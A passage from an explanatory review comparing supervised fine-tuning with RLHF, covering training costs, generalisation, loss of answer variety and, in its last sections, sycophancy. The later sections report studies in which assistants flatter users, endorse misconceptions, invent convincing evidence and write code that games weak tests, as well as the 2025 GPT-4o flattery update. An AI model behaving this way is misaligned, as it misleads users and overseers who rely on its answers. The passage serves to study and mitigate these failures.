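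SFT now takes more compute too, because demonstrations for reasoning models contain long chains of thought. Lambert puts the SFT dataset for Tülu 3, an earlier open model, at about 300 million tokens, and the one for Olmo 3 at about 20 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 20 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 44 petaflop/s-days, close to what InstructGPT's whole RLHF stage used.

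Reinforcement learning isn't always the more expensive stage. In *SearchSkill* (2026), which taught models to use search tools, SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 hours, while generating answers and reinforcement learning used most of the computing. But *DRT* (2026), which trained a model to reason about images, reports 1,600 H100-hours for SFT and 1,920 hours on the cheaper A100 for reinforcement learning. At the cloud prices it quotes, SFT cost about $8,300 and reinforcement learning about $4,300.

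### Engineering effort

A developer can run SFT with much the same code as pretraining because the loss is the same. RLHF needs a system that generates answers, scores them, updates the model and sends the new parameters to the chips that generate answers. For the 405-billion-parameter version of *Tulu 3* (2024), 16 chips generated answers while 240 trained the model, and the team ended reinforcement learning early because it ran out of compute.

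Reinforcement learning is also more likely to go wrong. Ettinger and colleagues lost at least one of the five days to instability. The $2.75 million covers only the chips and assumes that the team already knew its best recipe, so it excludes the work they did to make their reinforcement learning system four times faster.

Both methods require work on data quality. *Llama 2* reports that results improved when several thousand commissioned demonstrations replaced millions from outside datasets, and that data from different annotation companies produced noticeably different models. The human comparisons used in reinforcement learning need more upkeep than demonstrations, because the developers had to keep collecting new ones as the assistant changed.

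DPO avoids most of the extra engineering, and Raghavendra and colleagues consider it similar to SFT in both effort and computing.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer already has an SFT model and wants to make it better at professional work. One option is to buy N more demonstrations from experts. The other is to buy M comparisons and run RLHF. At GDPval's prices, and with $9,600 for the reinforcement learning run, the two options cost the same when

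361N = 86M + 9,600

The equation leaves out the cost of running SFT, which is tiny by comparison. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Raghavendra and colleagues estimate one chip-hour, or $1.75, per 10,000 examples.

The table also shows the result for short chat answers, using $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison.

| Comparisons | Expert tasks: cost of RLHF | Demonstrations for the same money | Chat answers: cost of RLHF | Demonstrations for the same money |
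|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $95,600 | 265 | $10,270 | 10,270 |
| 2,000 | $181,600 | 503 | $10,940 | 10,940 |
| 10,000 | $869,600 | 2,409 | $16,300 | 16,300 |
| 50,000 | $4,309,600 | 11,938 | $43,100 | 43,100 |

For expert tasks, nearly all the money is spent on paying people. One demonstration costs as much as 4.2 comparisons, so RLHF can be cheaper only if it takes fewer than 4.2 comparisons to replace each demonstration. If one comparison were as useful as one demonstration, RLHF would be cheaper from the 35th example onwards.

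A reward model needs a minimum amount of data, about 2,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the same holds here, a developer who can afford only 500 expert demonstrations would do better to buy them, because the same money would buy a nearly useless reward model.

For short chat answers, the reinforcement learning run costs more than collecting 14,000 comparisons. Even if a comparison were as useful as a demonstration, with demonstrations at $1.00 each, RLHF would become cheaper than supervised fine-tuning only after about 29,000 examples. If demonstrations cost $0.50 each, RLHF would never be cheaper under the same assumption.

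Paying experts more would raise the prices of demonstrations and comparisons by the same proportion, so their ratio would stay at 4.2. A more expensive RLHF run would favour SFT. If the run cost $226,000, like the extra training for Olmo 3, 2,000 expert comparisons plus the run would cost as much as 1,100 demonstrations.

Disagreement between raters also reduces the savings from using comparisons. *GDPval* reports that its experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Having three experts judge each pair would cost $258 per pair, which is most of the price of a demonstration.

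### Answers and judgements written by models

Model-written data costs a tiny fraction of these prices. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each of its comparisons. Ten thousand of each would cost $23 and $11 respectively. The data then adds little to the total cost, and the $9,600 run makes RLHF far more expensive than SFT.

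In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap data trains a good assistant. They spent equal amounts on human and model-written comparisons, pricing a human comparison at $1.30. They then trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the winning answers followed by DPO on the pairs.

A small model wrote the synthetic conversations and answers, and a larger one judged each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict. Each pair cost one or two cents, almost all of it for judging. For the helpfulness data, generating the text cost $16 and judging it cost $1,053.

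Model-written data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then progress stopped. The best human dataset overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at a budget of $13,000. On summarisation, human data was still behind at that budget. Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. One model's win rate on summarisation fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

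A language model also judged the final answers, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. Banerjee and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two members of their team on 50 answers per task. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, which is some reassurance, though the sample is small.

The quality of human data also varied a lot. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes became less helpful than the untrained base models, while models trained on comparisons by instructed annotators improved steadily as the budget grew. Combining human and model-written data in one run gave no clear benefit.

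Experts can also produce demonstrations faster by starting from a model's drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates the time saved using GDPval's times. Experts rated the work of GPT-5, a 2025 model, above a human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time falls only from 404 minutes to about 360. If every draft were good enough, the expert would still need 109 minutes to check each one, and a checked demonstration would cost about $86, the same as a judgement.

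Better models therefore spare people most of the writing and can do some of the checking. An automatic grader built for *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with each other. People still have to choose the prompts, write instructions for the judging model, test whether its verdicts are right, and supply answers in fields where models are weak.

Using models to write the data has made demonstrations that include reasons affordable too. Anthropic's three-million-token advice dataset, for example, didn't need experts to write out their reasoning. But models trained on such data may pick up unwanted traits from the models that wrote it.

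### Dividing a fixed budget

Most developers use both kinds of data, so they have to decide how much of each to buy. Raghavendra and colleagues tested different splits of examples between SFT and DPO in more than 1,000 training runs. They used between 100 and 20,000 examples for each of four tasks, on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. Above that, the best share of comparisons rose with the amount of data. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples that were one-quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations.

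Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often gave an answer without any working, and DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made this hard to change. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised the score on school mathematics problems by 15 to 20%.

The study also varied the price of a demonstration, from ten times that of a comparison to a fifth of it. After some initial SFT, buying comparisons was usually the better use of money. SFT remained better for small budgets, or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison. But these results are for DPO, which avoids the expensive reinforcement learning run.

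SFT is cheaper when a few hundred good examples are enough, or when an existing model can write the answers. Preference training saves money when experts take hours to write a good answer but much less time to judge one, and the developer can afford several thousand judgements. It loses that advantage when an answer takes as long to check as to write, such as a legal opinion in which the reviewer has to look up every citation. DPO is the cheaper way to train on preference judgements if the assistant doesn't need to learn from new answers during training.

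## Behaviour on unfamiliar tasks and variety of answers

Researchers often claim that RLHF prepares a model better than SFT does for requests its training examples did not cover, but makes its answers less varied. Both claims have support, but each holds only for some tasks.

### The first careful comparison

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested both claims on models built from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It compared an SFT model, an RLHF model trained from it, and best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one. Best-of-16 shows what the reward model can do without reinforcement learning.

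One task was to summarise Reddit posts from the data of Stiennon and colleagues, with news articles as the unfamiliar test. The other was to follow general instructions, and it had two unfamiliar tests. The easier one, AlpacaEval, drew its instructions from a mixture of other datasets. The harder one, Sequential Instructions, had requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

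GPT-4 compared each of a model's answers with a reference answer, and the model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won. A model might do well on unfamiliar inputs only because it does well on all inputs, so Kirk and colleagues also calculated a generalisation gap, the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones.

RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test. However, the performance of all three systems fell by about the same amount when they moved from Reddit posts to news, and again when they moved to AlpacaEval. The RLHF model's performance fell much less than the SFT model's only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues call the results "mixed" once they allow for performance on familiar inputs.

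GPT-4's ratings may also have overstated RLHF's advantage over SFT. In a small check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summary over the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's summary over the reference 8% of the time. Human raters chose each model's summary over the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it consists of the kind of input on which RLHF is supposed to help.

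To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One measure counted distinct sequences of words, and another used a language model to estimate how much the summaries differed in meaning. On both, the RLHF model's summaries of a single post varied far less than the SFT model's. They repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of base models, and got these scores at 6.7 billion parameters:

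| What varies | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, among summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, among summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, across different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, across different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

This RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. The LLaMA model and some smaller OPT models lost a little variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues see this loss as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model writes in one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 used the same kind of reward model but lost little or no variety across posts, so the reward model can't be the whole cause.

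A user who wants one good summary may not care about variety. On general instructions, where variety might matter more, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the methods. They note that their measures suit short texts and that RLHF models' longer answers distort the scores.

### Other kinds of preference training

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more methods, using the same base model and general instructions and adding training data on safety. Besides PPO-based RLHF and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety verdicts matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

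The clearest differences were in safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are safety datasets that were not used in training.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
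| RLHF with PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The SFT model received no safety data, so its figures are not a fair test of demonstrations. ORPO's results are more informative because it had the same safety data as the other preference methods. It did only slightly worse than PPO on familiar requests but far worse on unfamiliar ones. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term in ORPO's loss caused the larger gap on unfamiliar requests, though ORPO also differs from PPO in other ways.

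These results agree with Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF helps when inputs differ greatly from those in training. The effect on variety was also in the same direction. Measured by meaning, every preference method except ORPO gave less varied answers than SFT, although a score combining three measures hardly differed between methods.

RLHF can generalise well on one quality and badly on another, such as factual accuracy. Janiak and colleagues describe SFT as the worst at keeping its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but in their own AlpacaEval results, accuracy fell by 18.8 points for PPO, 13.5 for SFT and 10.3 for DPO.

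### When the rules change

The best-known evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and on street navigation, then tested it under different rules. In the game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model learned to give compass directions, but the test required "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

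Every model began with some SFT. Chu and colleagues then trained them further with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. The table shows performance under the new rules, measured as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
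| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The results were similar when the pictures changed instead of the rules. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT on black cards lowered it to 13.7%.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is striking because the model could already give left and right directions fairly well. Every navigation demonstration used compass directions, so the model could ignore the rule in the prompt without increasing its loss. The gains from reinforcement learning are less impressive in the card game, where the model still failed on about 85% of hands.

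These experiments did not use RLHF. A program checked each sum or direction, so there were no raters and no reward model with flaws to exploit. The program also flagged the model's wrong answers and let it try again, whereas an assistant writing a difficult letter has no such checker. Reinforcement learning raised performance under the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

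The experiment's warning about narrow demonstrations does apply to assistants, since such demonstrations can teach the wrong rule, as in the cheese example. The experiment also shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the SFT before it. Reinforcement learning failed to improve the base model, which rambled without any SFT, and it could not restore performance under the new rules after too much SFT.

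One response is to improve the demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the difference largely to the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close it in vision-language models. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues trained on a single rule per task, so demonstrations that mix several rules are also worth trying, as are demonstrations that explain their reasons.

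A developer could also change the loss. An ordinary SFT step raises the score of a demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets about twice the increase of one with a probability of 0.5. If the developer multiplies the loss by π, treated as a constant, the increase becomes proportional to π(1 − π), and the unlikely token gets about 1/250 of the increase that the likely one gets. The model then stays closer to what it would have written anyway, as it does in reinforcement learning, but it learns very little from demonstrations to which it gave a low probability, and these may be the most useful ones.

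Theoretical guarantees for RLHF are of limited use on unfamiliar tasks. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the error from training on n examples instead of unlimited data has an upper bound proportional to 1/√n, so four times the data halves the bound. The proof assumes a simple linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, but an unfamiliar task may break the second assumption.

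### Judging may be easier than answering

In practice, methods that train on the model's own answers usually do better than methods that don't, but it is not obvious why reinforcement learning should help. The reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, so it can't contain more than they do. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model and the assistant can represent the same set of preferences and training works perfectly.

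Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a learner can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every point. A reward model can learn the simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the behaviour that is best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search all possible behaviour.

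Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods to make the comparison fair. They trained the offline model directly on the human comparisons. For the online model, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the assistant write 25 summaries of each post, and trained it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The online model's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. Nearly tripling the number of prompts added almost nothing to the win rate, so the advantage did not come from the amount of training.

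Two further tests removed the difference in difficulty between judging and answering, which should remove the advantage of online training. In the first, the summaries had only two words, so writing one was barely harder than judging one. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was a summary's overlap with one particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

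Both results fit the explanation well. But these experiments don't directly compare RLHF with SFT, because both methods learned from preferences. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. They also prove that a simplified version of SPIN, the self-play method, makes the same average update as SFT, which suggests that practice without a separate reward model may add little.

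The explanation could account for the results on Sequential Instructions. "Complete every step" is a simple rule for judging answers that applies even to requests that look nothing like the training data. Kirk and colleagues also found that their reward model for summaries lost little accuracy when the subject changed. It predicted raters' choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% of the time on news, where raters agreed with each other less often.

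### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a different explanation, based on what a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, they based the reward only on whether the answer was correct and used no KL penalty. When SFT and reinforcement learning reached the same level on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had kept nearly all its other abilities, while the SFT model had lost much more.

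One explanation is that how much a model forgets depends on how far training shifts its answer probabilities, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. Many tasks have more than one good solution. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour, because it reweights answers the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards whatever solution the demonstrators used, which may be further away.

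In their key experiment, they took a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.60 to "4", 0.19 to "8", 0.01 to "0" and 0.20 to odd digits. The closest solution that is always correct gives odd digits zero probability and keeps the proportions of the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting probabilities is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Demonstrations that label every even image "0" are just as correct, but a network that copies them has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

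The divergence predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The relationship was the same for SFT and reinforcement learning. The fit for language models was looser, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's starting probabilities and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers a model trains on, and SFT can match or outperform reinforcement learning if someone finds suitable answers.

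Another experiment, on science questions, separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of learning from wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that contrasted correct demonstrations with another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The preservation of old abilities therefore comes from on-policy data, meaning data the model generates itself, which on-policy distillation also uses.

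This may explain the navigation result, where SFT seems to have destroyed an ability the model already had, though it is less certain to apply to RLHF. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the perfect solution nearest to the starting model, but only when the reward marks each answer as either right or wrong. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so there is usually one best answer and no equally good one closer to the starting model. RLHF therefore depends more on the KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started.

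The two explanations can both be true, but they make different predictions. On two-word summaries, Swamy and colleagues' account predicts no gain in quality from online training, while Shenfeld and colleagues' account still predicts less forgetting. For unfamiliar tasks, a good test would compare SFT and RLHF models that had moved equally far from the same starting point. If RLHF lost its advantage, distance would be the better explanation. If the advantage remained and was larger on tasks where answers are easier to judge than to write, that would favour Swamy and colleagues' account.

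The card game can't settle the question, because checking a sum is much easier than finding one and the SFT models had probably moved a long way too. Swamy and colleagues have some evidence that distance isn't the only factor, since their online and offline models trained with the same KL penalty and still differed. But an equal penalty doesn't guarantee that the two models moved equally far.

### Why preference training narrows the answers

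Part of the reason is that SFT averages over the demonstrators' answers, while RLHF averages over the model's own. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the two methods as minimising the KL divergence in opposite directions. If half the demonstrators write formally and half casually, an SFT model that never writes casually has an enormous loss, so it must learn both styles. Under RLHF, if both styles score equally well, a model that has stopped writing casually loses no reward, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

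Small differences in score make the effect much stronger. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters prefer the first 62% of the time. The reward model should then score it half a point higher. By the formula for the optimum, the first answer's probability is

σ(0.5/β)

At β = 1, this is 62%, the same as the raters' preference. At β = 0.1, it is 99.3%, and at the 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, it is above 99.99%. At these lower values, the model almost always chooses the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse*, a summary of a 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, argues that this loss of variety is the correct solution to the objective that developers wrote down, so better optimisation won't fix it.

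Raters' tastes may narrow the answers further. If people find familiar text easier to read, they may prefer it even when it is no better. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality q plus a small bonus for familiarity, α log π_start. The optimum becomes

π ∝ π_start^(1 + α/β) · exp(q/β)

If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 80% and 20%, training without the familiarity bonus leaves those probabilities unchanged. With a bonus of α = 0.1, raters would choose the more familiar answer only 53% of the time, a bias that few people would notice. But training with β = 0.1 would raise that answer's probability to 94%.

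Stiennon and colleagues' raters, comparing summaries by RLHF models, showed no preference for those to which an SFT model assigned higher probability. This is some evidence against the theory that raters favour familiar text. However, the test covered only one task, and a summary's probability also depends on its length, so the bias could still matter elsewhere.

According to the formula, a stronger KL penalty should preserve variety. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries became less varied and generally worse. They do not explain why, but their result shows that real training runs can end up far from the theoretical optimum. Lambert reports that several recent recipes for training models to use tools have dropped the penalty. In one of them, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the developers left it out.

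SFT can affect variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured models after each stage of training and distinguished variety in single-token predictions from variety in whole answers. SFT and reward-based training affected these two kinds of variety differently, so a developer who checks only one may miss a loss in the other.

The loss of variety is easiest to see in creative work. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes models whose writing all sounds alike and which refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. It also makes a model less useful for brainstorming, for generating attacks to test another system, and for best-of-n sampling, which doesn't help if all the candidates are the same.

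Users can get some variety back by raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more probable. Janiak and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1 made every method's answers more varied and less concise without making them less accurate. But Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and their RLHF model still wrote almost the same summary 16 times.

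## Flattery and invented facts

Critics of RLHF say it teaches a model sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes its answers less accurate, while critics of SFT say that copying expert answers teaches a model to make up facts. There is evidence for both criticisms, though either method can cause either problem.

### Early evidence of flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy on factual questions fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

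Those assistants are long obsolete, and their behaviour alone doesn't show that RLHF caused the problem. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and for answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

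Using this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback to please users and to repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

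### The GPT-4o update

A much more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

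The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The usual checks missed the problem. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

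This is strong evidence that a badly chosen reward can make a widely used assistant flatter people. It also suggests that a better reward can prevent this, since earlier versions of GPT-4o were also trained with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question, who has more reason to enjoy agreement than a paid rater.

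### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. At the RLHF optimum, the rate of agreement changes by

E_new[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, exp(r/β))/Z

The covariance is the average of g · exp(r/β) under the starting model, minus the product of the averages of g and exp(r/β). Z, the normaliser in the formula for the optimum, is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in the paper means stronger optimisation.

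In the three-answer example, only answer B agrees that people use a tenth of their brains. It has a starting probability of 0.30 and a reward of 2, so the average of g · eʳ is 0.30 × 7.389, or 2.217. The average of eʳ over all three answers is 3.776, and 0.30 times that is 1.133. The covariance is the difference between 2.217 and 1.133, or 1.08. Dividing it by 3.776 gives 0.29, which matches the rise from 0.30 to 0.59 in the table.

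Under weak optimisation, only average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.4. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, agreement falls to 28% under weak optimisation (β = 5) but rises to 50% under stronger optimisation (β = 1). A developer who checked only a lightly trained model would conclude that the reward discouraged flattery.

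Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward for agreement back to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement gets the higher average reward when the log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive on average. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. If raters prefer it 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten but only 1% of the time against the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons, yet its average log-odds are about −0.09. The raters' strong preference for that one kind of correction outweighs their mild preference for agreement over the others.

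They suspect the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but it would fit OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, while the corrections scored higher on the majority.

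They next applied best-of-n sampling to an SFT model. As the number of candidate answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. They had measured the reward gap on a different model's answers, so it predicted the change in agreement on answers that weren't used to measure it. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model.

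Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over the rest. In the example, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.23, so λ is 1.20 and the reward for agreement drops from 2 to 0.80. The new optimum is 0.61 for correction, 0.30 for agreement and 0.09 for refusal. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum.

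The penalty leaves the original 30% in place, so it can't remove flattery the model learned earlier. It also needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, including agreement by hint or omission. Training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the penalty.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A model can also please raters by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and short programming tasks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then PPO. People who didn't know which model had produced an answer judged whether it was correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

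For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgements of the same kind of task and another trained on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because the judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted after SFT | Wrong answers accepted after reinforcement learning |
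|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved on either task. Both the SFT and RLHF models made up evidence for their answers, but the RLHF model's invented evidence was more convincing, while the SFT model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. When the models were rewarded for true correctness, they improved at the task and misled people far less often.

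A later check of the code found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound persuasive.

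Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems, switched to a newer base model that reasoned before answering, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They then reintroduced the missing-information problems but kept their other changes. Accuracy barely rose above chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the shortened passages.

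The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers shorten their inputs, and that real supervisors don't have time to read long documents either. This fairly describes some supervision, but the team's original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these restrictions.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The programming result has withstood criticism better. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In that experiment, however, the reward came from automatic tests, not from a model of human preferences.

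### Flattery and helpfulness

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared SFT directly with several versions of RLHF. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and how helpful it was. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness |
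|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| PPO with an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

PPO roughly doubled sycophancy, but it also made the model much more helpful. The KL penalty reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness. The auditor, the paper's proposed method, kept nearly all the helpfulness and brought sycophancy almost back to the SFT level.

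The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal state and estimates whether a high-scoring answer deserves its score. The developers train it against a second model that learns to get high scores without being detected. During RLHF, they multiply each reward by a power of the auditor's estimate, so answers that the auditor rates as unlikely to deserve their scores receive little reward. The reward model's internal state apparently contains information about flattery that its single score leaves out.

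These models are small and the researchers were testing their own method, but two other models of similar size showed nearly the same pattern. In another experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also became more sycophantic, going from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded flattery.

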